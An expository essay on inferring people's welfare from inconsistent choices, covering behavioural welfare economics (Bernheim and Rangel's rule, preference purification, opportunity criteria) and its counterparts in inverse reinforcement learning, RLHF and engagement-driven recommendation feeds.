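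This elegant account fits participants who foresaw what they would do, but it fits the gym members badly, because they expected to go far more often than they did. It also assumes that reading is unpleasant when the phone is within reach, which Ruth could confirm or deny. If she reports that she forgets the phone after two pages, the 1 in the table is much too low, and picking up the phone looks like an error again.

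So the observer needs evidence other than Ruth's choices, such as what she expected, how the evening felt and whether she was later glad of the limit. Participants with limits became somewhat more likely to say that their phones made their lives better. Beshears and colleagues warn against taking such reports at face value but still think economists should give them "some standing".

### Wanting without liking

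Some neuroscientists think that a temptation can grow stronger without becoming more pleasurable. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. In experiments that began in the 1980s, Kent Berridge, Terry Robinson and colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in rats' brains. The rats no longer sought food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips at sugar. In later experiments, rats with raised dopamine activity worked harder for sugar when they met a cue for it, but they didn't lick their lips more.

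Berridge uses "wanting", in quotation marks, for a pull that is distinct from "liking" and from a considered desire for a goal. Robinson and Berridge argued in 1993 that addictive drugs make the brain's "wanting" system more sensitive, so that people may crave a drug more while enjoying it no more than before. Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge (2020) later produced "wanting" for something painful. They stimulated part of the amygdala in rats whenever the rats approached a rod that gave electric shocks, and the rats kept going back to touch it.

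The distinction is well supported in rodents but less certain in people. Some patients who take dopamine-like drugs for Parkinson's disease start to gamble or shop compulsively, which fits the theory. But Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) found that a drug that raises dopamine increased both how much people enjoyed music and how much they would pay for it. Robinson and Berridge still defend their account of addiction in a 2025 review. None of this shows that Ruth's phone affects her the way drugs affect addicts.

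A rat that returns to the rod desires it if desires are dispositions to act, but probably doesn't if desires are tied to pleasure. An observer can avoid choosing between these theories by treating someone's persistence as evidence that an option attracts her, weaker evidence that she enjoys it, and still weaker evidence that she would choose to go on being attracted to it.

### Wanting what does one harm

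Beshears and colleagues contrast revealed preferences with "normative preferences", which represent a person's true interests. This contrast doesn't distinguish between two ways a choice can go wrong. A person may choose something she doesn't want, or she may want something that is bad for her. An observer who infers her desires from her choice is mistaken only in the first case.

Bernheim distinguishes direct judgements, which concern things a person cares about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, which concern the means to those things. In his example, a woman picks a closed box because she remembers it as containing bananas, but it contains pears, which she likes less than the apples in the other box. Her direct judgement about which fruit she prefers is sound, but her indirect judgement about which box to pick is mistaken. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has exposed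 many errors about means but has never shown that people like some things "too much".

*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein 2020) describes an overweight man who would like to diet but orders high-calorie lunches without knowing what is in them. His orders misrepresent what he wants, and a menu with calorie counts might change them. Another man might read the counts, have no wish to diet, and order the same food because it is delicious. The lunch may do him just as much harm, and a doctor could reasonably tell him that he is making his life worse, but his order still reflects what he wants.

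Sunstein thinks that regulators may sometimes override even an informed choice for the person's welfare, though with great caution. He also doubts that many judgements are purely direct, since people usually want apples, for example, for the taste or for their health. If so, people can often be wrong about whether a choice will get them what they want. But anyone who alleges such an error has to say which belief was false, and ideally correct it and see whether the person chooses differently.

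Ruth passes that test and is still dissatisfied. She has known for months that one clip turns into two hours, and she watches anyway. The evidence that she wants something else is that she says so, keeps buying novels and would welcome a limit on her phone. If none of that were true and she watched contentedly every night, the videos might still be bad for her, but her friends would have little reason to insist that she wanted to read.

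## Correcting choices without overruling the chooser

Ruth's friends favor her novel partly because of what she says about it. A helper who distrusted her words would need another way to sort her good choices from her bad ones, and if he relied on his own opinion of novels, he would be overruling her. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel looked for a method that relies on neither the chooser's words nor the helper's opinion. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), they treat choices as guidance in their own right, so they don't begin with a theory of the objectives behind those choices.

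### Unambiguous choice

Suppose Marta's employer offers a retirement plan with two funds that hold the same shares, one with low fees and one with high fees. She can put 3 percent of her pay into either fund or save nothing.

| What the employer does | Marta's options | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Enrols her in the cheap fund unless she objects | cheap fund, expensive fund, nothing | stays in the cheap fund |
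| Enrols her only if she applies | the same | saves nothing |

The default is a frame, because it changes what she does without changing what she can have. On Bernheim and Rangel's rule, she unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the frame. Write *C*(*X*, *f*) for what she chooses from a menu *X* in frame *f*. Then

*x* P∗ *y* if and only if *y* ∉ *C*(*X*, *f*) for every frame *f* and every menu *X* that contains both.

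Marta never picks the expensive fund, so the rule ranks both the cheap fund and saving nothing above it. But she saves in the cheap fund under one default and saves nothing under the other, so the rule doesn't rank those two. Her employer can conclude that dropping the expensive fund wouldn't harm her, but it can't use the rule to decide which default to set.

The rule can't produce a loop like the fruit shopper's. If it ranked apples above pears, pears above plums and plums above apples, then whichever fruit she took when offered all three, a higher-ranked one would be available, and her choice would contradict the ranking. This argument works only if the observer knows what she would take from the full set, and the fruit shopper could never afford to choose among all three.

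Bernheim proved in 2016 that P∗ is the only ranking with three properties. It contains no loops, it ranks *x* above *y* whenever the chooser never chooses *y* with *x* available, and it never implies that she could have improved on a choice that the observer has accepted as sound. The second property requires every comparison in P∗, and the third rules out any other, because ranking *x* above *y* when she once soundly chose *y* over *x* would imply that she could have chosen better. Anyone who wants a verdict on Marta's saving therefore has to reject one of her two choices as unsound.

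When a frame changes how much someone will pay, the rule gives a range. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who were given the mug first, would sell it for a median of $7.12. If one student had both valuations, the mug would be worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to her. Someone spending her money for her would help her by buying it at $2 and harm her by buying it at $8, but the rule can't determine whether buying it at $5 would help or harm her.

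All this assumes that the observer can tell a frame from an option. Neumann removed the dinner guest's inconsistency by describing the slices more fully, and someone could likewise treat "saving by default" and "saving by application" as different things. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the choice. If a planner picks a red car for a driver, the car is still red, but it is no longer one she picked herself. They count features that depend on who chooses as frames, mainly for the practical reason that a planner couldn't otherwise learn anything from what the driver would choose. That is a good reason for the planner, but it doesn't show that the driver is indifferent to who chooses.

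### Discarding a frame

Marta's choices favour saving if the observer counts only what she does when her employer enrols her, and saving nothing if he counts only what she does when she has to apply. To discard either set of choices, he needs a reason that doesn't already assume whether she wants to save.

Bernheim and Rangel reject two obvious ways of deciding which of her conflicting choices to follow. The first is to follow whatever she chooses in most frames. But an observer can multiply frames at will, for instance by printing the form in different colours, and she may decide best in a rare frame that happens to explain the options well. The second is to let her choose between her own choices. But that choice has a frame too, and adding it to the record can only create more conflict unless the observer has already decided to give it priority.

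When deciding which choices to set aside, Bernheim and Rangel prefer evidence that the chooser misperceived the options. In their example, a man chooses *x* when he hears both options described, and *y* when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or a brain scan shows damage to his visual system, we have reason to discard his choice of *y* without deciding whether *x* is better. They apply the same reasoning to addiction, citing research on a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards. Addictive drugs make this system exaggerate the connection between cue and reward, so Bernheim and Rangel would set aside choices that an addict makes near such cues. Bernheim later warned that this argument depends on the biology of addiction and doesn't cover everyone who breaks a plan.

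In 2016 Bernheim also changed the theory behind the rule, basing it on the idea that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being when we understand our options. Like the psychologists who think that people construct preferences when asked for them, he doubts that anyone carries a complete ranking in her head, and he expects people to weigh things differently in different settings. If so, two conflicting choices can both be sound, and the conflict alone never shows that one is a mistake. He counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options or their outcomes, given the information she had, and would choose differently without the misunderstanding.

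Suppose a short quiz shows that Marta thought she would lose her savings if she changed jobs, although the form said otherwise. A colleague corrects her and she applies. The observer can now discard her earlier failure to apply, and under the rule, saving ranks above not saving. But the evidence could also support the opposite ranking. She might not have noticed that the plan was taking 3 percent of her pay, and might leave as soon as someone showed her a payslip.

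Bernheim describes an experiment on this principle he ran with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi. Suppose one asset invests $10 at 6 percent a day, compounded for 15 days, and another pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth about the same, because 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 24. A man who forgets about compounding will expect only 10 + (15 × 0.60) = $19 from the first. If he is willing to pay three quarters of whatever he expects to receive, he will pay up to $18 for the second asset but only $14.25 for the first. At a price of $16, he turns the first one down and forgoes a $2 gain, judged by his own valuation of the second. Failing a test on compound interest is a reason to disregard his lower valuation, although the gap between the two valuations doesn't by itself prove a mistake.

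The researchers used this method to evaluate a course in financial education. Participants learned a good deal about compound interest, and on average their valuations moved in the right direction. Yet their decisions were no better overall, because they had responded to the course's motivational rhetoric rather than its substance. An evaluator who looked only at test scores, or at whether people invested more, would have judged the course a success.

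Few studies meet Bernheim's standard. He faults Chetty, Looney and Kroft for assuming that shoppers err when the price tag leaves out sales tax. Most shoppers knew about the tax, and a tag that includes it might make them dwell on giving money to the government. That would change how they weigh the purchase without correcting any misunderstanding. This weakens the case for discarding the choices shoppers make when the tag omits the tax, although many may still have forgotten the tax at the shelf.

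The observer doesn't always have to settle which frame is right. Bernheim and two colleagues studied default contributions to American retirement plans. In the usual frame, workers act as if changing their contribution were extremely costly, and most explanations of this imply that the cost would nearly vanish in some other frame. Even so, the best default doesn't depend heavily on which frame counts, because only workers who opt out bear the cost, and they tend to be the ones who act as if it were small. The choices of thousands of workers can therefore help narrow down a sensible default, even though Marta's own choices may leave her interests unclear.

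### Modelling the error and subtracting it

The economists Botond Köszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a more ambitious method, which Bernheim discusses, as do Infante and colleagues. The observer describes how people make mistakes, uses their choices to estimate both their preferences and their mistakes, and works out what they would have chosen without the mistakes.

Suppose a fair coin has landed heads five times, and a man chooses a ticket that pays 9 on tails over one that pays 10 on heads. The tickets are equally likely to win, so he has picked the smaller prize without improving his odds. If he likes money equally well however the coin lands, he must think that tails is more likely. An observer can replace that belief with the true odds and conclude that he would want the other ticket. This inference is persuasive because we know the odds and can safely assume that he wants more money.

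Bernheim points out that both conditions rarely hold at once. A physics student will pay up to $60 for a security worth $100 if she passes a test. Nobody knows her true chance of passing, and she might value money more if she passes and has something to celebrate. Bernheim would look for a factual error. If she thinks she has passed 70 percent of her science tests and the records show 90 percent, the observer can remind her and ask again. If she now offers $80, the observer discards the $60 offer, without having to estimate her beliefs or her taste for celebration.

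Other economists would correct for more. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor treating an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments. If the answers violate expected utility theory, the doctor fits a model in which the patient overweights some probabilities and dreads losses, then removes both tendencies before choosing a treatment. Harrison and Ross would usually leave such pessimism in place. For the pessimist in their insurance example, removing it would turn her gain from the policy into a loss, so whether the policy benefits her depends on whether pessimism is part of what she wants.

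Even a perfect model of behaviour can leave this question open. Bernheim imagines a model in which people choose the option with the highest score *s* among those whose score *u* passes a threshold. One economist takes *u* to measure how much a diner likes each dish and *s* to measure how much it catches his eye, so the diner orders the most eye-catching dish that he likes well enough. Another economist swaps the labels, so the diner orders his favourite among the dishes he notices. Both economists predict the same order every time, but they disagree about which meals are good for him.

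### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues use the term "preference purification" for attempts to recover the preferences someone would have shown if she had reasoned without error. They argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent with a coherent ranking of everything, inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent does. Psychologists study the shell, but the agent itself has no psychology, and the economists who rely on it don't explain how it arrives at its ranking.

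To test the idea, they imagine a man named Joe who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine a SuperReasoner who shares Joe's tastes and feelings but has unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but he may still not know how to weigh health against enjoyment. If his reasons don't settle the matter, he can take whichever food is in front without making an error. Joe's choices would then vary with the display even if his reasoning were perfect, so there would be no hidden preference to recover.

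Some psychologists divide thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. Infante and colleagues argue that this theory doesn't show that the reflective system is the missing agent, because nothing in it implies that slow thinking produces complete and consistent preferences. The slow system evolved later and may mainly help when the fast one runs into difficulty.

This objection is strong against anyone who assumes that a coherent ranking lies behind every inconsistent choice, but much weaker where people misunderstand facts. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that a household makes a mistake when it pays more than necessary for identical electricity. Marta's false belief about changing jobs is a mistake of this kind, and her colleague can correct it without assuming that she has ranked everything else.

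Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, turns the objection into a dilemma. If hidden preferences are states that people are actually in, then everyone whose choices shift with the frame is acting against her own better judgement, which is hard to believe of Joe. If they are instead the preferences people would have if they were better informed, they can be a poor guide to present interests. Someone who knew everything in print might lose all desire to read, but that wouldn't show whether reading is in her interest now. Thoma proposes starting from what the person already cares about and asking what sound reasoning would add. This makes her present concerns the standard, and they may not yield a complete ranking.

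### Valuing opportunity instead

Robert Sugden goes further and gives up ranking options by a person's interests. He ranks only the sets of options open to her. By his opportunity criterion, she is better off whenever she gains new options without losing any old ones. He addresses his advice to citizens rather than a planner, and argues that each citizen can see why she would want more opportunity, whatever she ends up choosing.

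An observer who follows Sugden doesn't have to decide which of Marta's choices was a mistake. But he learns nothing about which default is better for her, because both give her the same options as long as she can easily join or leave the plan. Thoma notes that Sugden offers no way to compare two sets of options unless one contains everything in the other. Ruth's case is awkward because she would welcome an app that locks her phone at nine, even though it takes an option away.

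Thoma concludes that Sugden's criticisms don't justify so large a change. They succeed against economists who assume complete hidden preferences, but Bernheim and Rangel's rule, as Bernheim reinterpreted it, doesn't need such preferences. Infante and colleagues had treated the rule as closely related to purification, since both discard choices that people make when their reasoning is impaired. Thoma is right that the resemblance is superficial, because an observer who has discarded choices based on misunderstandings can still leave Joe's cake and fruit unranked, as the SuperReasoner example supports doing.

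### Weighing one frame against another

A planner who has to set a default must rank the options, even when a person's choices differ between frames. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, suggest treating this conflict like a disagreement between people. Economists comparing policies that help some people and hurt others often weight each person's gains and losses, and they accept that the weights express a value judgement; Naik and Reck apply weights to frames instead of people.

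Suppose that Marta acts as if saving were worth 6 more to her than not saving when it is the default, and 2 less when it isn't. If the first frame has weight *w*, saving has a weighted value of

6*w* − 2(1 − *w*) = 8*w* − 2,

which is positive whenever *w* is above ¼. Now add a plan with a smaller contribution, worth 2 in the first frame and 1 in the second. With equal weights, the larger contribution wins by 2 to 1.5. But a cautious planner who can't rule out that either frame alone is right will compare the worst cases, which are −2 and 1, and pick the smaller one. Naik and Reck find that caution favours setting the default at whatever contribution someone would choose if changing it cost her nothing. It counts against extreme defaults, which can look attractive to a planner who is sure that inertia is a bias.

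The calculation needs a common scale, so that 6 in one frame can be weighed against −2 in the other, and Naik and Reck say that this is as hard as comparing utility between people. They also assume that some frame shows what the person ought to choose, even if nobody knows which. Bernheim's account of how people form judgements gives no reason to expect that such a frame exists. The method is still useful, because two planners who disagree about Marta can find out whether they disagree about the facts or about *w*.

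### What the observer has to add

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that everyone who works on this problem should state the values they rely on. They show that defining welfare in advance may violate normative individualism, roughly the principle that what is good for someone depends on her own judgement. A doctor who removes a patient's pessimism about risk may violate this principle if the patient would stand by that pessimism on reflection. They propose a standard of "consumer autonomy", which respects people's choices less strictly than economists traditionally have, to leave room for correcting errors.

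Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, goes further and argues that no method can rank a person's options by her welfare while staying neutral about what she ought to care about. The observer has to decide, among other things, how finely to divide the options, which features matter to the person, what rule she uses to choose, and how her experience is affected when her preferences are satisfied. Kolmar concludes that when economists use revealed preference theory to judge welfare, it always contains claims about what is good for people regardless of their attitudes.

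That conclusion seems too strong. An observer who treats the cake's position as irrelevant may be imposing his own view, but he could also ask Joe whether he cares where the cake is. If Joe says no, the assumption depends on Joe's attitude, so Kolmar's argument is strongest against an observer who refuses to ask. Bernheim accepts that some reliance on people's reports is probably unavoidable here.

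Even unanimous choices need interpreting. The dinner guest never takes the largest slice when another is available, so the rule ranks every other slice above it. A host who followed the rule would hand him a smaller one, although he would enjoy the largest most and there is nothing rude about eating what one is given. Bernheim gave a general version of the problem in 2008. Let *g*(*x*) be how virtuous an option is and *f*(*x*) how much good it does the chooser, and suppose that the well-being he gets from choosing *x* is

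*f*(*x*) − α[max *g* − *g*(*x*)],

where max *g* is the virtue of the best option on the menu and α measures his guilt at falling short of it. If α is large enough, he always picks the most virtuous option. His choices are perfectly consistent and they contain no information about *f*. In a later paper on this difficulty, the one that describes Norma, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) combine choices with people's reports of how they feel.

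So an observer cannot settle a disputed choice from behaviour alone with any of these methods. He has to accept something the person says, adopt a theory of how her mind works, or decide for himself what matters. Some of these are easier to check than others. Bernheim contrasts two things a woman might say on opening a box of pears. "I would have been happier with apples" may only mean that she now sees the choice differently. If she says that she forgot the pears were there, she is reporting a belief, and an observer can often test a belief by asking factual questions before the box is open. An observer who uses Bernheim and Rangel's rule, with Bernheim's later standard for discarding choices, therefore takes less on trust than he would with the alternatives, but he leaves more questions open.

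The rule does not rank Ruth's novel against her videos. She already knows how her evenings will go, so the observer has no misunderstanding to correct and no frame to discard. A friend who wants to rank them anyway can believe her when she says which she wants, argue that temptation distorts her choices at night, or decide that reading is better for her.

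## What an AI system can infer from behaviour alone

A friend can ask Ruth whether she would rather read, but many AI systems have little evidence except a record like her phone log. Engineers try to work out people's goals from such records using inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores actions and their results, and a program learns by trial and error how to earn the highest total score. In the inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the program looks for the reward function that best explains someone's behaviour.

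The method is useful because many goals are hard to write down. A chess program can count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, but there is no obvious score for scrambling an egg, an example from Rawat and Rust's survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A robot that only copied a cook would repeat her mistakes and might be helpless in an unfamiliar kitchen. If it had learned her goals, it could look for its own way to reach them. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

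### The choice standard as a formula

Since people don't always take the best option, most versions of the method assume that they are noisily rational, which means that they are more likely to take an action the more valuable it is to them. The probability of action *a* is

P(*a*) = e^(β*Q*(*a*)) / Σ e^(β*Q*(*b*)),

where the sum covers every available action *b*. *Q*(*a*) is the value of the action to the person, including later rewards, and β measures how reliably she picks better options. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always takes the best.

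Suppose a driver can take a coast road worth 4 to him or a motorway worth 2, and β is 1. He takes the coast road with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²), or about 0.88. An observer who sees him take the coast road on 88 trips out of 100 can run the calculation backwards. β times the difference in value is the natural logarithm of 88/12, or about 2, so the observer infers that the coast road is worth about 2 more to him than the motorway if β is 1, or about 1 more if β is 2. In both cases the formula assigns the higher value to the road he takes more often, which makes it an algorithm for applying the choice standard.

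Economists who study sequences of choices reached the same formula independently. According to Rawat and Rust, these economists usually assume that the driver always picks the better road, but for reasons that the observer can't fully see. He may, for example, have had a dental appointment near the motorway on each of the other 12 trips. Computer scientists often treat such trips as random lapses. The two explanations fit the record equally well, but a navigation app designed to treat the motorway trips as lapses might direct him along the coast on a day when he has an appointment near the motorway.

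### Goals and errors

In Rubinstein and Salant's example, a man always takes the food he likes least, so his choices are consistent but reverse his real ranking. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer faces this difficulty with everyone. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the person's goals into actions and contains all their biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*).

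Now define −*p* as a planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. It follows that

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*).

A person with the opposite goals and the opposite way of pursuing them behaves identically. Ruth's evenings fit at least three such descriptions:

| Her planner | Reward for videos | Reward for reading | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | 1 | −1 | watches videos |
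| Minimises reward | −1 | 1 | watches videos |
| Watches videos whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | watches videos |

Watching a person for longer would not show which description of her desires is correct. Under Afriat's theorem, several utility functions can also fit the same purchases, but further purchases usually reduce their number. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the competing descriptions still all fit her behaviour.

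When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds only a few characters to the program, so the true description and its opposite are about equally simple. A helper who picked the opposite description would work to give the person what she least wants.

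Crude descriptions may also be simpler than the true one. A program can list everything Ruth does and add a line giving her a reward of 1 for doing it, while a realistic program has to specify her errors in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals would have to give the size of this effect for each product. They conjecture that the crude descriptions are simpler, but they prove the result about reversed signs for any programming language in which the reversal is short to write.

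The minimising planner is implausible, because someone who avoided her goals in every situation would need as much skill as someone who pursued them. But this objection relies on knowledge of how minds work, so it supports the conclusion that the observer needs more than behavioural data. Because people routinely agree about what others want and where they make mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

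Lewis's principles of rationalization and charity are assumptions of this kind. An interpretivist who accepts them can say the minimising description of Ruth is false. A mentalist will want evidence from outside the record. A behaviourist can decline to separate goals from errors, but then has no grounds for telling a helper which of Ruth's choices to correct.

The more practical difficulty is choosing between milder descriptions, since ruling out perverse planners doesn't settle whether Ruth prefers reading but gives in to temptation at night, or prefers videos but makes unrealistic plans on Sunday.

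### Wrong assumptions about error

One reply is to tell the program what mistakes people make. This works only if the assumptions about those mistakes are good enough. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, illustrates this with a simulated person moving around a grid. She looks only a few squares ahead, so she heads for a reward at the bottom without noticing the one at the top. An observer who treats her as noisily rational will conclude that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of a person's errors reduced the accuracy of the inference far more than the errors themselves did.

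An observer who understands someone's errors can even learn from them. A perfectly rational driver who preferred the coast road would take it every time, so the observer would learn only that he prefers it. The noisy driver takes it 88% of the time, and an observer who knows β can infer from this how strongly he prefers it.

The program can also be wrong about what a person could have chosen. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because she can't judge a cheaper one well. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she values flashy packaging, much as an observer who didn't know what Tony believed would think he preferred Bella Napoli. In the most extreme case, the person's feedback is the worst possible for her true goals among the options the robot assumes she had, so the robot shifts its estimate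 towards the opposite goals.

Some mistakes matter much less than others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a program that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no departure from that assumption, while one that assumes noisy rationality tolerates many. The driver's case suggests that an error about β does not affect the ranking, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this in general. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that a wide class of models tolerates no error about how much people discount the future or how their actions affect the world.

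A tiny error about how someone discounts future rewards can matter a great deal. Suppose she values tomorrow's rewards at 90 percent of today's. Giving up 900 today for 1,000 tomorrow then has no net value to her, and neither does an exchange a hundred times larger. An observer therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether the stakes are 1,000 or 100,000. If he assumes 91 percent, he will see a gain of 10 in the smaller exchange and 1,000 in the larger one. His error grows with the stakes, and nothing in her behaviour limits how large the stakes could be.

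Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They first prove that an observer's model can be almost exactly right and still lead to a very wrong reward. Their proof uses an artificial person who departs from the model at precisely the actions in the record. They then assume that behaviour responds to goals more regularly. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has led someone to prefer it to vanilla, making it more rewarding still won't reverse her preference. Under a technical version of this assumption,

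average of ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*.

θ\* stands for the person's true goals and θ̂ for the observer's estimate of them. *D* measures how far, on average, her behaviour departs from what the model predicts. The constant *c* is larger when behaviour singles out one set of goals more sharply. If the assumption holds, halving *D* halves the limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the flights. People generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's estimates improved as the researchers moved from a model of near-perfect flying to one closer to how people flew.

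These results don't contradict the theorem about discounting, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of goals fits the record, whereas many fit in the example with the 900 and the 1,000. By assuming this, they also set aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The researchers could tell which model of the players was better because they knew where the pad was, but nobody can similarly check what Ruth wants from her evenings.

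In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study someone who is still learning a task and so performs badly at first. They assume either that her average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero or that her behaviour settles into noisy rationality. They prove that under these conditions some methods let an observer recover her goals, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

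An observer can also intervene, as an economist could by telling Tony that Vesuvio is open. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proposes this for confirmation bias, which leads people to learn more from results that favour their choice than from results that count against it. Someone who only watches can't tell a biased user from an unbiased one whose environment has differently scaled payoffs. Experiments like this can settle particular questions about error, but they can't remove the general ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed person would respond to every experiment as the real person would.

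A similar problem affects language models, which companies often train on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that using one fixed value of β for all judgements is inadequate, because people's biases depend on context. Its method uses a language model to spot judgements that a bias may have affected, and adjusts β for them. A judgement with a β of 0 would have no effect on what the system learns. These adjustments improved what the system learned even when the language model spotted biases imperfectly. But the paper also warns of paternalism, since a language model is deciding that people didn't mean the preference they expressed, much like the doctor who removes a patient's pessimism before choosing a treatment.

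### Treating speech as behaviour

Another reply is to let the program use what people say as evidence of what they want. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell makes human behaviour the ultimate source of information about what people want, and speech is a kind of behaviour. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* works within a framework that treats feedback as a choice from all the feedback someone could have given. On this approach, Ruth chose to say "I want to spend my evenings reading" when she could have said "I like my evenings as they are".

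The formula for noisy rationality then applies to her words. Suppose an observer thinks she is equally likely to prefer videos or to prefer reading but give in at night, and both accounts predict her phone log equally well. If she gets 2 more units of utility from saying something true than from saying something false, and β is 1, she will tell the truth with probability 0.88. If she says that she wants to read, the observer becomes 88 percent confident that she does, whereas another hundred nights of the log would have left him at 50 percent.

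This calculation assumes that Ruth tries to tell the truth and knows what she wants. Speech is also part of the behaviour that the planner produces, so a Ruth whose planner and goals were both reversed would say the same thing. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values and rationality change with culture, with the order of questions and sometimes after hearing an argument. A program therefore can't simply adopt a person's account of her own errors.

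A program that listens to Ruth must still assume that people are usually sincere about simple wants, but that assumption is much easier to state and defend than a complete list of their biases. Listening can replace many doubtful assumptions about why she picks up her phone with fewer assumptions about why she speaks.

### Two selves and one feed

Most social media companies rank posts by predicting what users will do with them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or he may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. The host could more safely assume that he wanted a refill if the bowl had held salad.

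In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self who share one feed. After each item, the impulsive self may be hooked, with probability *p*, and move on to the next item at once. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Every item also takes time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the average length of a session is

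1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and its average value to the reflective self is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first part of each formula covers the items that the reflective self wanted, and the second part covers those that the user watches only because the impulsive self is hooked. Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8:

| Chance of being hooked (*p*) | Items watched | Value to the reflective self |
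|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |

A company that measured only session length would see steady improvement. But once *p* rises above about 0.91, visiting is no longer worthwhile, and a user who foresees this stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If *p* is 0 and *q* is 8/9, the user again watches nine items on average, but they are worth 18 to her, three times as much as the nine in the table. A system can't distinguish the two cases from session length alone. Problems other than impulse can also lengthen sessions. For example, someone may keep watching a long series of instructional videos because it takes so long to reach what she came for.

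In this model the company wants only to make its users happy, so the failure comes from how it reads their behaviour. Engagement is a good guide to satisfaction when no content is very likely to hook people and all of it has similar value. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users after a session to find out whether a feed is like this. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but they can show where engagement and satisfaction rise together, and the company can keep using its behavioural data in those cases.

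Whether people return is also useful evidence, because in the model the reflective self makes that decision. This partly defends the choice standard, since one kind of choice can correct what we infer from another. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than infer from behaviour, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Someone who thought the preferences of Ruth's evening self were equally real would calculate her welfare differently.

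In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks what users can do for themselves. In this extension of the model, the reflective self decides whether to start on an item and the impulsive self decides how long to continue. Shirali imagines someone who wants calm music while working, although songs by a favourite singer would keep her listening for longer. She can teach the service to offer calm music by refusing those songs, but she loses some enjoyment each time.

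Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, and other listeners' behaviour leads the service to favour the singer. Refusing is worthwhile only if she plans more than

10 / (10 − 8) = 5

steps ahead. If the singer were worth 9, she would have to plan more than 10 steps ahead. A listener who doesn't look that far will play what the service prefers her to play, and the service will keep offering it.

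A button that signals disinterest can help, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If the singer's songs hold the listener's attention twice as long as calm music and pressing the button lowers her payoff by 1, the critical horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. She can then play some of the songs and still make clear that she wants something else. Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the service understands their strategies, so this may be harder for real listeners. The result still suggests that people can correct a system more easily when they can tell it something as well as react to what it offers.

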